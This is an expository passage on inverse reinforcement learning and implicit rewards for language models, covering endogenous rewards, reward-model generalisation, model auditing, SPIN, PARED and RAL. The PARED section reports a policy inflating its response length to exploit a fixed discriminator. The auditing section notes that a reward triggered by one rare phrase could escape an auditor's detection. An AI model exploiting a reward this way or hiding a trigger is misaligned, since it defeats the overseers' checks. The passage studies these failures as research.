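DPO extracts a reward from a model trained on comparisons. In *Generalist Reward Models*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that any model trained to predict the next token already contains a usable reward.

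At each step, a language model computes a number called a logit, $f(s,a)$, for every token $a$ that could follow the text $s$. The probability of a token is $\exp f(s,a)$ divided by the sum of this expression over the vocabulary. In reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus, the best policy has the same form, but with a soft Q-function $Q(s,a)$ in place of the logit. $Q$ is the reward for choosing $a$ plus the value $V(s')$ of the text $s'$ that results:

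$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_{a} \exp Q(s,a).$$

(These formulas set the weight on entropy to 1.) If we treat the logits as $Q$, we can solve for the reward of each token:

$$r(s,a) = f(s,a) - V(s') = \log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - V(s').$$

Li and colleagues call this the endogenous reward. They prove that the logits of a model trained by next-token prediction solve a form of IRL that uses only recorded text, because both procedures maximise the probability of the same tokens. When we add up the token rewards, each intermediate $V$ cancels and the whole response gets $\log \pi(y \mid x) + V(x)$. The model that gave "is blue" a probability of 0.4 would give it a reward of $\log 0.4 = -0.92$ plus $V(x)$, which is the same for every response to the prompt.

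The token rewards are arbitrary because the $V$ terms are potential-based shaping. Adding 3 to every logit after "The color of the sky is" changes none of the probabilities, but it moves 3 points of reward from "is" to "blue". *LC-ERD* (2026) claims that the maximum-entropy assumption makes the reward unique, but its proof selects the smallest reward that fits, a convention that doesn't show which token deserves the credit. Li and colleagues accept that the true reward can't be recovered even with full knowledge of the expert's policy, so they judge the endogenous reward by how well it compares responses and how well it trains a policy.

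For ranking, the endogenous reward is the log-probability of the response, so it is a good guide if likely text tends to be good text. But Rafailov and colleagues point out that a model should learn about a misconception that half of all people believe, without asserting it half the time. If the misconception appears more often than the correction in the training text, it gets the higher endogenous reward. The endogenous reward also tends to be lower for long answers. A hundred tokens with a probability of 0.8 each have a total log-probability of −22.3, far below the −0.92 for "is blue". DPO's implicit reward is less exposed to both problems because it divides by the reference probability, so a response gets no credit merely for being short or common.

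Training a model on its own endogenous reward makes its most likely responses likelier. Suppose a model assigns responses A, B and C probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent and serves as its own reference policy. Penalised training with $\beta = 1$ squares these probabilities and rescales them to 78, 20 and 2 per cent. As $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, A's probability approaches 100 per cent. This improves the model if its most likely answer is usually right and otherwise entrenches its mistakes. Li and colleagues also warn that a model could amplify its own biases.

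Their theoretical guarantees are weak for long responses. The preference rates that the endogenous reward predicts differ from the true ones by at most $H\varepsilon/2$, where $H$ is the number of tokens and $\varepsilon$ is the largest error in any token's log-probability in any context. For 200 tokens and an error of 0.01, this bound is 1, which any two probabilities satisfy. They also prove that the shortfall from the expert grows at most like $H\varepsilon$ after reinforcement learning and $H^2\varepsilon$ after imitation alone. Both are worst-case bounds, so they don't prove that reinforcement learning produces the better policy.

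The experiments, which Li and colleagues call initial, are more encouraging. RM-Bench tests whether a reward scores the better of two responses higher. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the endogenous reward was right 70.2% of the time on average, against 70.1% for the best of four trained reward models. Asking the same Qwen model whether an answer is correct, and using the probability of "Yes" as the reward, achieved 64.6%. But the endogenous reward's average was raised by its score of 84.7% on chat. It scored 56.7% on maths, 53.2% on code and 49.4% on the hardest pairs, which is slightly worse than guessing. Asking the model directly scored 57.8% on those pairs. The Qwen model had also already been trained as an assistant, so the test doesn't show that a raw pretrained model would do as well.

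The endogenous reward can also change with the instructions in the prompt. In a test with preferences from four fields, its accuracy on the academic preferences was 77% with instructions for academic writing and 30% with instructions for entertainment. A developer could therefore adjust the reward without any training, but a poorly chosen instruction could make it less accurate than random guessing.

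Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own endogenous reward, and its average score on five maths benchmarks rose from 33.0% to 38.8%. In the example they show, the original model drifted into nonsense and Python code, while the trained model gave a short, clear solution. We would expect this change from concentrating the model on likely text, even if the reward could not recognise correct mathematics. They did not train the model on any other reward, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from this one.

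### Why rewording matters

We can test whether probabilities make good rewards by training an implicit and an explicit reward model on the same comparisons. The explicit model applies a linear layer to a language model's hidden representation of the complete prompt and response. The implicit model uses the log-ratio from DPO as its reward. Razin and colleagues investigated why earlier studies had found that implicit models ranked new responses less accurately, even when both kinds used the same language model, data and loss.

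Razin and colleagues show that an implicit reward model can learn to recognise good answers without learning to write them, which counts against the plausible explanation that it has to learn the harder task of writing them. For correct responses to score 2 points above incorrect ones with $\beta = 1$, their total probability need not grow by more than a factor of $e^2$, about 7.4. If that probability starts at one in a billion, the model can recognise correct responses while almost never producing them. They confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. An implicit reward model based on Pythia-1B, a small open model, recognised valid cycles in 99.3% of test comparisons but could not generate any. An explicit reward model recognised them in 98.0%.

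The better explanation is that probabilities depend on exact wording. Suppose "Yes" beats "No" in training, and we then use the models to compare "Sure" with "Nope". An explicit model can use the similarity between the hidden representations of "Yes" and "Sure". If those representations stay fixed, training an implicit model changes only the logits of "Yes" and "No". The log-probabilities of "Sure" and "Nope" change by the same amount, so the gap between their rewards stays at zero. Razin and colleagues prove that in this setting, with responses of one token, an implicit model does no better than chance on tokens absent from training. An explicit model can rank them correctly if the hidden representations separate good responses from bad ones.

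With longer responses, the effect can reverse the ranking. Probabilities at each position add up to one, so raising the probability of one phrasing can lower that of another with the same meaning. Razin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer agreement with a statement over disagreement, using four wordings of each. Both kinds of model were perfect on these wordings. On paraphrases, the explicit models remained perfect, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time.

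That experiment used very few wordings, so it exaggerates the problem. The researchers also trained six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on larger datasets. In both experiments, the hidden representations could change during training, unlike in the proof. Here are the average accuracies on the larger datasets.

| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | New chat comparisons | 75.2% | 64.6% |
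| General chat | Paraphrased or translated responses | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Maths | New maths comparisons | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Maths | Maths responses in a different form | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Explicit reward models handle new wording better, but the implicit models trained on chat were ten points more accurate on maths and code. Razin and colleagues do not settle why. A developer who expects familiar topics in new wording has good reason to train an explicit model, but the choice is less clear when the topics change. Explicit models also put wider gaps between responses, relative to the overall spread of their rewards, which makes reinforcement learning easier.

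These results don't refute the endogenous reward, because it comes from vast amounts of text that say the same thing in many ways. But the gap persisted when Razin and colleagues removed the reference policy from the implicit reward, so plain log-probabilities can have the same problem. A comparison on paraphrased responses would test Li and colleagues' claim more directly than the average score on RM-Bench.

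### Auditing a trained model

An auditor may want to know what a model's training rewarded. If the auditor can compute probabilities under both the trained model and its reference policy, the implicit reward provides an answer. Suppose training with RLHF lowers the share of toxic responses to a prompt from 20 to 2%. If training found the best policy, the average toxic response lost

$$\beta\left(\log\frac{0.98}{0.80} - \log\frac{0.02}{0.20}\right) = 2.51\,\beta$$

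relative to the others. An auditor who looked only at the trained model and assumed a uniform reference would get $3.89\,\beta$, and would wrongly credit training with an aversion to toxic text that the original model already had.

Inferring a fine-tuned model's reward is in one respect easier than inferring what people want. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that we can't separate a person's goals from their mistakes without knowing how they choose, but developers know roughly how RLHF turns a reward into a policy. An outside auditor, however, may have only a sample of the model's outputs.

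*Insights from the Inverse* (2024) applies IRL to an RLHF-trained model by treating its responses as expert demonstrations. It adds a linear layer to the original language model, so that the reward of an output is a weighted sum of the components of its hidden representation. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the difference in average features between the expert's outputs and generated ones, much as in Abbeel and Ng's method. The loss also includes a penalty when non-toxic outputs do not score higher than toxic ones by a margin, and the penalty is heavier when the toxic outputs score higher.

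This last requirement limits what the audit can show. If the loss itself lowers the reward for toxic outputs, a low reward for toxicity is weak evidence that RLHF taught the model to avoid it. The method is better suited to examining a known goal, for example by checking which kinds of toxic text get the lowest reward, than to finding an unknown one.

Inferring a single reward also hides how many others would fit the model's behaviour. The *Alignment Auditor* (2025) uses a Bayesian method that assigns probabilities to different rewards and updates them as evidence arrives. Suppose an auditor thinks it equally likely that training penalised all insults or only swear words. Prompts that lead to crude insults can't separate these hypotheses, because both predict fewer crude insults after training. But on prompts that invite polite insults, suppose the first hypothesis predicts an insult in 10%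 of responses and the second in 40%. If the auditor samples ten responses to these prompts and one is an insult, the probability that training penalised all insults rises from 50% to 91%.

The calculation works only for hypotheses that the auditor has thought of, and only with prompts on which those hypotheses predict different outputs. If training had rewarded insults after one rare phrase, the auditor would not discover this from ordinary prompts, and could become very confident in a reward that omits that rule.

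## Does learning a reward from demonstrations beat supervised fine-tuning?

In published experiments, language models usually improve when developers follow supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with training on a reward learned from the same demonstrations. Training on the reward without SFT works less reliably. Most of these experiments trained models of 7 billion parameters or fewer and used other language models as judges. The reason the reward helps is also unclear, because the traditional explanation may not apply to text.

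### How mistakes compound

The traditional explanation is that a policy trained only on an expert's text never learns what to do after its own mistakes. Suppose the policy picks a wrong token with probability $\epsilon$ while it is still on the expert's path, and every token after the first mistake is also wrong. A first mistake at token $t$ of a response with $T$ tokens spoils $T-t+1$ tokens, so the expected number of wrong tokens is at most

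$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \epsilon\,(T-t+1) = \frac{\epsilon\, T(T+1)}{2}.$$

With an error rate of one in a thousand, this comes to about 20 tokens in a 200-token response and 80 in a 400-token one. A policy that recovered immediately would make 0.2 and 0.4 errors on average. Ross and Bagnell showed in 2010 that errors can grow with the square of the length, even in a decision process with only three states.

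The remedy mentioned earlier, in which an expert supplies the right action in the states that the policy itself reaches, is called DAgger (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011). Foster, Block and Misra (2024) explain in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that its benefit depends on how much loss a single mistake causes if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If that loss is small, the total loss grows only in proportion to the length of the sequence. A clumsy phrase in an email does little harm, but a wrong figure early in a calculation can ruin the whole answer, and DAgger's guarantee is then no better than that of plain copying.

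Few developers could pay experts to supply the next token after every mistake a language model makes. IRL instead uses a learned reward to correct the model's own responses.

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) doubt that this argument carries over to text. A driver who drifts out of a lane can steer back, but an ordinary language model can't delete a token. It can write a correction, though the mistake remains in the response.

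### Why length need not hurt SFT

The calculation above also assumes that the error rate per token stays the same as responses get longer. SFT minimises $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$, which fits the distribution of complete responses. Foster and colleagues proved that the mismatch between this distribution and the expert's can be bounded without any reference to length. If the expert always gives the same response to a prompt, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the policy's average reward falls short of the expert's by at most

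$$\frac{8R \log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of demonstrations, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies that training can choose from, and the total reward of a response lies between 0 and $R$. With 10,000 demonstrations, a million candidate policies, $R = 1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the shortfall is at most 0.015, whether the responses have 200 tokens or 2,000.

The proof counts responses that differ from the expert's anywhere, rather than counting wrong tokens. The two texts are identical until the first difference, so the chance that they differ is the same whether we follow the expert's text or the policy's. The older analysis measured errors on the expert's text and then had to allow for the policy's text being different, which introduced the square.

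The bound can depend on the response's length if the reward isn't a single bounded score. If every token earns up to one point, $R$ equals the length and the bound grows in proportion to it. If experts also answer the same prompt in different ways, as people do, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with the square of the length. Foster and colleagues prove that even an algorithm that can question the expert cannot avoid this in general. For a bounded score on the whole response, length still has no effect.

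A more serious limitation is the assumption that some candidate policy matches the expert exactly and that training finds the best fit. A small model imitating GPT-4 is unlikely to meet this assumption. In Foster and colleagues' experiments, SFT did not get worse as tasks got longer in a simulated walking task or an Atari game. The results for simplified text generation were similar but less clear-cut. Compounding mistakes are therefore a weak general argument for IRL, though they may still matter when a model can't match its demonstrator.

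### A reward adds no information

Swamy and colleagues raise a broader objection. A reward model contains only what it learned from the data, so using it to score the policy's own responses adds no new human judgements. The data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, implies that going through a reward model can lose information about what people want but can't create any.

They also prove that fitting a reward and then optimising a policy for it, with an entropy bonus, gives the same policy as fitting the policy directly, provided two conditions hold. The rewards the model can represent must be exactly the log-probabilities of the available policies, and both stages of training must find the exact optimum. In the three-response example, we fitted a reward to demonstrations of A, B and C, found the best policy for it, and got back 60, 30 and 10 per cent, which SFT would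 have learned in one step.

### Judging may be easier than writing

Swamy and colleagues argue that a good reward may be simpler than a good policy. For example, we can check a route through a maze just by seeing whether it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but to produce one we need the right turn at every junction. If neural networks learn simple rules from fewer examples, limited data may be enough to learn an accurate reward but not an accurate policy. Reinforcement learning can then use computation to find a policy that scores well on that reward.

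Under this hypothesis, the reward helps by limiting the search to policies that are best for some simple reward, whereas direct training searches all the policies that the network can represent. The two-stage method therefore adds an assumption about the task, that a simple reward explains what people want.

Swamy and colleagues used human comparisons of summaries to train Pythia models to summarise text. Starting from the same SFT model, they fitted a reward model and a policy to the same comparisons, training the policy with direct preference optimisation (DPO). They then sampled 25 summaries per prompt from the policy, scored them with the reward model, and used the best and worst as a new comparison for another round of DPO. GPT-4o preferred the resulting summaries, even though no person had supplied new labels.

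More training steps can't explain the gain, because it also appeared when both methods trained for the same number of steps. The number of samples doesn't seem to matter much either, since nearly tripling the number of prompts barely helped. A reward model much smaller than the policy also selected summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy, as we would expect if judging summaries is simple.

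A comparison of two kinds of reward model gives more ambiguous evidence. Models with a separate scoring layer predicted held-out preferences better than rewards computed from a policy's probabilities. Swamy and colleagues interpret this as a sign that a policy is harder to learn than a reward model. But Razin and colleagues found that a reward computed from a policy's probabilities can recognise correct answers even when the policy cannot generate them, and they attributed its worse performance to its dependence on exact wording.

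These experiments all used comparisons labelled with the response a person preferred. A discriminator trained on demonstrations learns only to recognise the demonstrator's responses. That may be even easier, but it isn't the same as judging quality.

### Self-play fine-tuning

Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) avoids a separate reward model. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, start from an SFT model and repeat three steps:

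1. Sample a response $y'$ from the current policy $\pi_t$ for each prompt in the demonstration data.
2. Pair it with the demonstration $y$, and treat the demonstration as the preferred response.
3. Train a new policy with the DPO loss on these pairs, using $\pi_t$ as the reference policy.

In their 2026 tutorial, Zeng and colleagues describe SPIN as a game in which one player, the discriminator, separates demonstrations from generated text and the other tries to imitate the demonstrations. Because the discriminator is the policy's log-ratio, $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_t(y \mid x)\big)$, a single update trains both players. Once the policy matches the demonstrators, the demonstration and the generated response in a pair are equally likely to appear in either order, so training no longer changes the policy on average.

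SPIN is closer to SFT than it looks. Swamy and colleagues consider a version that drops the log-sigmoid and simply widens the difference between the log-ratios of the demonstration and the generated response. With fresh samples from the current policy, the generated responses contribute nothing to the average gradient:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi}\big[\nabla \log \pi(y' \mid x)\big] = \sum_{y'} \pi(y' \mid x)\,\frac{\nabla \pi(y' \mid x)}{\pi(y' \mid x)} = \nabla \sum_{y'} \pi(y' \mid x) = \nabla 1 = 0.$$

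Only the demonstration term remains, and it is the SFT gradient. In the usual version, the average gradient at the start of each round is also the SFT gradient, multiplied by $\beta/2$, because $\pi$ equals $\pi_t$ and both log-ratios are zero. SPIN differs from SFT only later in the round, when it gives more weight to pairs in which the policy's own response still has the higher log-ratio.

Chen and colleagues nevertheless reported promising results in early 2024. They started with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that had already been through one pass of SFT on UltraChat dialogue data, and drew 50,000 demonstrations from the same kind of data. After one round of SPIN, the model performed about as well as one trained using DPO with 62,000 new comparisons. After the second round, it did better on most benchmarks.

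### Learning who wrote the text

A method that learns to tell demonstrations from the policy's own text may pick up differences unrelated to quality. Suppose a stronger model wrote all the demonstrations and ended nearly every one with a bulleted summary. A discriminator can identify those demonstrations by their bullets, and a policy trained on its score would learn to add bullets to bad answers. Sun and van der Schaar (2024) warn in *InverseRLignment* that such quirks of wording and format can dominate the reward. Preference comparisons usually avoid this problem because the same model writes both responses.

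Their remedy is to leave the demonstrations out of the discriminator's training data:

1. Fine-tune the initial model on the demonstrations.
2. Sample responses from the initial model and from the fine-tuned one.
3. Train a discriminator to tell the two sets of samples apart, and use its log-odds as the reward.
4. Sample many responses from the fine-tuned model and keep the one with the highest reward.

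Both sets now come from versions of the same model, so the discriminator has fewer irrelevant differences to use. The optimal discriminator's log-odds are $\log\big(\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{init}}(y \mid x)\big)$, which is the implicit reward from the previous section with $\beta = 1$. The method therefore pushes the model further in the direction SFT already moved it.

Suppose the initial model gives A, B and C equal probability, and incomplete training brings the SFT model only to 50, 30 and 20 per cent. The rewards are then 0.41, −0.11 and −0.51. Penalised training from the SFT model with $\beta = 1$ would give 66, 24 and 11 per cent, which corrects the shortfall in A but overshoots the demonstrated 60 per cent. The reward contains no information from the demonstrations that the SFT model failed to learn.

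Sun and van der Schaar tested the method on Anthropic's Harmless and Helpful prompts, with GPT-4 as the demonstrator. They trained GPT-2 on the Harmless task and Gemma 2B on the Helpful task. GPT-4 also judged the responses. The table gives the percentages of wins, ties and losses for the first method in each row.

| Comparison | Harmless | Helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Selection by demonstration reward against plain SFT | 68 / 15 / 18 | 93 / 4 / 3 |
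| Selection by preference reward against plain SFT | 49 / 26 / 25 | 94 / 4 / 2 |
| Demonstration reward against preference reward | 42 / 35 / 23 | 32 / 30 / 38 |

The demonstration reward did better than the preference reward on the Harmless task and slightly worse on the Helpful task. Rewards trained by directly comparing demonstrations with model samples did less well, which supports the warning about authorship. But each selected response was the best of many attempts, while plain SFT had only one. The table shows that the reward can pick good answers, but it doesn't show that training on the reward produces a better policy. These models are far weaker than current ones.

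### Learning a reward without sampling

Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied an approach that can learn from a fixed set of demonstrations without generating any text. It builds on inverse soft Q-learning (IQ-Learn), which treats a model's logits $f(s,a)$ as a soft Q-function. As in the previous section, the reward for a token is $r(s,a) = f(s,a) - V(s')$, where $V(s')$ is the value of the text that results. For one demonstration, a common form of the objective is

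$$\max_f \; \sum_t r(s_t,a_t) \;-\; V(x) \;-\; \lambda \sum_t r(s_t,a_t)^2.$$

The first two terms add up to $\log \pi(y \mid x)$, so with $\lambda = 0$ this is SFT. The last term penalises large token rewards and pulls the logit of each demonstrated token towards the value of the text that follows it. Training therefore links each token to later text without the model generating any responses. SFT doesn't constrain the logits this way, because adding the same number to all of them at one step leaves its loss unchanged.

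According to Zeng and colleagues' tutorial, which Wulfmeier co-wrote, the method kept responses diverse, performed well on tasks, and produced a reward as well as a policy. If so, at least some of the benefit of IRL doesn't depend on letting a model learn from its own mistakes.

### Training the reward and policy in turn

In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained separate reward and policy networks in turn, using the artificial comparisons between demonstrations and samples described earlier.

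Their main test used demonstrations from UltraChat and started from a Mistral-7B model that had already been through SFT. MT-Bench is a set of two-turn conversations that a language model scores out of 10. RewardBench measures how often a reward gives the better of two responses the higher score. For SPIN, RewardBench evaluates the implicit reward.

| Model | MT-Bench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
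| Starting model | 5.37 | 55.9% |
| SPIN, round 1 | 6.16 | 43.8% |
| SPIN, round 2 | 3.29 | 38.9% |
| IRL, round 1 | 6.33 | 68.5% |
| IRL, round 2 | 6.60 | 69.8% |

After one round, the two methods produced similar conversation scores. In the second round, IRL's score rose slightly and SPIN's collapsed. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, was 41.2% for IRL and 24.8% for SPIN, compared with 39.9% for the starting model. A separate reward model may make repeated training more stable, but these SPIN results come from the developers of the IRL method. Chen and colleagues reported further gains in their own second round of SPIN, so the collapse could reflect the settings used here.

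The size of IRL's advantage over SFT is harder to determine. The starting model is an SFT model, but the comparison doesn't include one that received the same amount of additional SFT, so some of the rise from 5.37 to 6.60 might have come from further training of any kind. Although the reward's overall accuracy rose, its accuracy on safety comparisons fell from 62.2% to 48.9%, about the level of guessing.

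In a second experiment, a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model learned to summarise from 10,000 summaries written by a 6.9-billion-parameter model. GPT-4o preferred the small model's summaries to the larger model's 24% of the time after SFT and 33% of the time after IRL. The learned reward also agreed increasingly well with human preferences it wasn't trained on. But the larger model had already been trained on human comparisons through RLHF, so its summaries carried some of that information. The experiment shows that IRL can extract preferences from the outputs of a model trained on them, but it doesn't show whether IRL would work if no preference data had been used at all.

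### A reward with readable features

A large reward model can learn to recognize who wrote a response without anyone noticing. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, tried to make the reward easier to inspect with a method called PARED. It reduces each response to eight numbers, which are scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, the proportions of five topics, and the length. A logistic discriminator uses these numbers, their squares and their pairwise products to estimate the probability that a response is a demonstration. The reward is the logarithm of that probability. PARED then trains the policy by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, while repeatedly refitting the discriminator to recent responses.

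Language models wrote the demonstrations, despite the paper's title. GPT-5.1 answered Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless prompts once for adults and once for children, and DeepSeek-V3.2 answered prompts from UltraFeedback. The table gives each trained model's win rate against its original version, as judged by Gemini 2.5 Flash, excluding ties. The original models, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma 3 4B, were already assistants.

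| Test | SFT | PARED alone | SFT, then PARED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Anthropic prompts, 4,000 demonstrations | 79.0% | 72.1% | 85.8% |
| Qwen, Anthropic prompts, 500 demonstrations | 57.9% | 64.6% | 65.5% |
| Gemma, Anthropic prompts, 4,000 demonstrations | 50.1% | 51.7% | 61.8% |
| Qwen, UltraFeedback, 4,000 demonstrations | 56.1% | 71.7% | 66.6% |

SFT followed by PARED beat SFT alone in every test. Without SFT first, PARED was worse than SFT in the first test, about equal to it on Gemma, and better in the other two. Wiliński and colleagues chose the SFT models by their loss on held-out data, which makes it less likely that more SFT would have closed the gap. With 4,000 demonstrations on Anthropic's prompts, the method that came closest to PARED on Qwen was SFT followed by DPO, which was trained to prefer demonstrations to saved model responses, much like one round of SPIN. It reached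 82.0%, and its margin of error overlapped with PARED's.

Besides the demonstrations, PARED used helpfulness and harmlessness scores from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. To see how much these scores contributed, Wiliński and colleagues trained SFT models on the plain average of these scores. For Qwen on Anthropic's prompts, this reduced the win rate from 79.0% to 73.8%, so the weights learned from demonstrations seem to have been important. For Gemma, the plain average worked better than learning from demonstrations how to combine the scores, raising the win rate from 61.8% to 75.9%.

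The results also depended on refitting the discriminator and on the choice of features. When the researchers stopped refitting, the SFT-trained Qwen model's average response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, compared with 532 for the demonstrations, and its win rate fell to 58.1%. By then the discriminator scored the model's text above a real demonstration about 92% of the time. The large positive weights on length made the cause easy to find. Refitting kept responses near 648 tokens, and removing length from the features raised the win rate of PARED alone from 72.1% to 84.6%, above that of SFT.

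The discriminator's ability to tell two models' responses apart was also a poor guide to how well it chose between answers. In another test, it had to distinguish GPT-5.1's responses from those of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. It ranked a random GPT-5.1 response above a random GPT-OSS response 83% of the time for adults and 91% for children. But when it picked the best of 16 GPT-OSS responses, the judge preferred its choice to a random alternative only 54% of the time for adults, which was within the margin of error of chance, and 63% for children. Wiliński and colleagues suggest that the 16 responses were too similar. The discriminator may also have learned features that identify GPT-5.1 without making an answer better.

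It is therefore unclear what the policy learns from such a reward. In the runs that started from SFT, the policy's win rate rose even though its features moved further from those of the demonstrations, so closer imitation can't explain the gain, at least as measured by these eight features. Wiliński and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gain may reflect the judge's preferences in style or length. Their margins of error also don't cover differences between training runs. Human ratings of the same responses would help show whether the policy learned to give better answers or only answers that another language model prefers.

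## Can example answers replace a correctness checker in training reasoning models?

On some tasks, developers can replace the language model that judges answers with a verifier, a program or rule that checks whether an answer is correct. For example, a verifier might run tests on code or compare a number with the known solution. Developers use verifiers to train reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. A reward learned from example answers can match a verifier on some short tasks, but the experiments that showed this provided help that may not be available on harder tasks.

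### What verifiers leave out

Verifiers work only where a program can recognise a correct answer. No program can check whether a literature review is useful or an experiment is well designed. Experts often can, and good examples of both are easy to collect. Even where a verifier exists, it may cover only part of what people want. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bug fix that passes every test but is of little use to the programmer because it replaces a whole function with unfamiliar code.

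A policy also learns nothing from a right-or-wrong reward until it gets something right. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, trained models to produce a film quotation and rewarded them only if the whole quotation appeared. A model that started with a success rate of about 3.5% learned the quotation after about 40 steps without progress, but a smaller model that started at about 0.5% never did. In a group of eight samples, the chance of at least one success is 25% at the first rate and 4% at the second. They found that partial credit can overcome this problem.

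SFT doesn't need a lucky success, but example answers usually come without the working that led to them. For a reasoning model, the probability of an answer $y$ is a sum over every line of reasoning $z$ that could precede it:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \sum_z \pi(z, y \mid x).$$

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) points out that nobody can compute this sum because there are too many lines of reasoning. Plain SFT avoids the sum by training the model to answer immediately. Inverse reinforcement learning also avoids it, since a learned reward can score the answer and leave the policy free to find its own reasoning.

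### One training step of RAL

Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, introduced Reinforced Adversarial Learning (RAL), which trains a policy and a judge side by side. The judge is a language model that does the job of the discriminator in GAIL. In the multiplication experiment, one training step works as follows:

1. The policy receives 128 questions, such as 1,234 × 5,678, and makes eight attempts at each. An attempt consists of reasoning followed by a final answer.
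2. A program strips out the reasoning. Attempts without a readable answer get a reward of zero, and the judge never receives them.
3. For each remaining attempt, the judge receives the question and the answer, and produces one token: A for an example answer or B for one of the policy's. The probability it gives to A is the reward.
4. An algorithm named group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) subtracts the average reward for the same question from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. It makes attempts with a positive result more likely, reasoning included, and the others less likely. A KL penalty keeps the policy near its starting point.
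5. The judge trains on the policy's answers and the matching example answers, to get better at telling them apart. It skips this update if its recent accuracy is above 90%, because a judge that rejects nearly everything gives the policy little to learn from.

Here are four attempts at the question above, with invented scores from the judge.

| Final answer | Judge's reward | Push on the policy | Verifier's reward | Push on the policy |
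|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,006,652 (correct) | 0.60 | +1.53 | 1 | +1.73 |
| 7,006,642 | 0.30 | +0.22 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 8,106,652 | 0.10 | −0.65 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Unreadable | 0 | −1.09 | 0 | −0.58 |

If the correct attempt were missing, the verifier would give every attempt zero and the policy would learn nothing from this question. The judge's rewards would still favour the near miss.

### What a perfect judge would reward

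The best possible judge has the same form as the best discriminator in GAIL, $D = p_E/(p_E + \pi)$, where $p_E$ is how often the examples give an answer and $\pi$ is how often the policy gives it. Suppose a question has one correct answer, which the examples always give and the policy gives with probability $q$. Wrong answers then get a reward of 0 and the correct answer gets $1/(1+q)$, which is 0.95 when $q$ is 5% and 0.5 when $q$ is 100%. GRPO rescales the rewards for each question, so this judge would have the same effect as a verifier.

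When a problem has several correct answers, a perfect judge also rewards resemblance to the examples. Suppose the task is to make 24 from 2, 4 and 4. The examples give (2 + 4) × 4 in 90% of cases and 4 × (2 + 4) in 10%, while the policy gives each half the time. Both answers are correct, but the judge gives the first a reward of 0.64 and the second 0.17. The rewards become equal only when the policy uses the two forms as often as the examples do.

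RAL uses the judge's probability as the reward, whereas AIRL would use the log-odds. Bou and colleagues found the probability more stable in practice. One reason, given by Damani and colleagues, is that the probability always lies between 0 and 1, while log-odds can grow without limit and make the policy's updates erratic.

A real judge falls short of this ideal because it must recognise the right answer to reward it. RAL's judge must also judge each answer in a single token, without working through the problem first.

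### RAL against a verifier

Bou and colleagues tested RAL on three tasks that have a verifier, which they used only to measure results. The first was multiplying two four-digit numbers. In the second, Countdown-Code, the model edits a small Python file so that an arithmetic expression using each of three or four given numbers once equals a target. The third was working out a molecule's chemical formula from SMILES, a notation that writes the molecule's structure as a line of text. All the models came from the Qwen3 family, and each test used 800 questions not in the training data.

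| | Multiplication | Countdown-Code | Chemical formulae |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy size (parameters) | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 8 billion |
| SFT | 0.005 | 0.449 | 0.945 |
| Verifier | 0.938 | 0.858 | 0.679 |
| Judge and verifier multiplied | 0.925 | 0.854 | 0.776 |
| RAL, judge the same size as the policy | 0.861 | 0.718 | 0.773 |
| RAL, largest judge | 0.949 (4 billion) | 0.878 (32 billion) | 0.816 (32 billion) |

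The figures for multiplication and formulae are the share of correct answers. For Countdown-Code, they are average rewards, where a solution earns 1 if it passes the test, 0.2 if it is readable but fails, and 0 otherwise. If every solution was readable, about 85% passed with RAL, 82% with the verifier and 31% with SFT.

RAL's lead over the verifier on the first two tasks is too small to be conclusive, because the 95% margins of error are about two percentage points and overlap. RAL also trained for longer than the baselines, since its judge has to learn the reward first. On multiplication, the larger judges nearly matched the verifier after 2,000 steps and caught up by 3,000. On Countdown-Code, the largest judge overtook the verifier by 4,000. Bou and colleagues report the best score each model reached on the test questions during training. Scores fluctuate, so a longer run has more chances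 to reach a high score by luck. It is also unclear how much the verifier runs would have gained from the same extra training.

The judge's size mattered more. With a judge no larger than the policy, RAL fell well short of the verifier on multiplication and Countdown-Code. The best judge on Countdown-Code was about 19 times the size of the policy. Training with such a large judge is expensive, although developers can discard it afterwards.

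On chemical formulae, RAL clearly beat the verifier but scored 13 points below SFT. Counting atoms may need little written reasoning, so a model can learn to give the formula directly. Bou and colleagues suggest that the verifier may have scored poorly because its reward was all-or-nothing. The policy started out less accurate on this task than on the others, so more of its groups would have contained no correct answer. A judge can still rank the wrong answers in such a group, and RAL produced a usable signal for substantially more groups than the verifier. A verifier that gave partial credit for each correct atom count would have been a stronger baseline.

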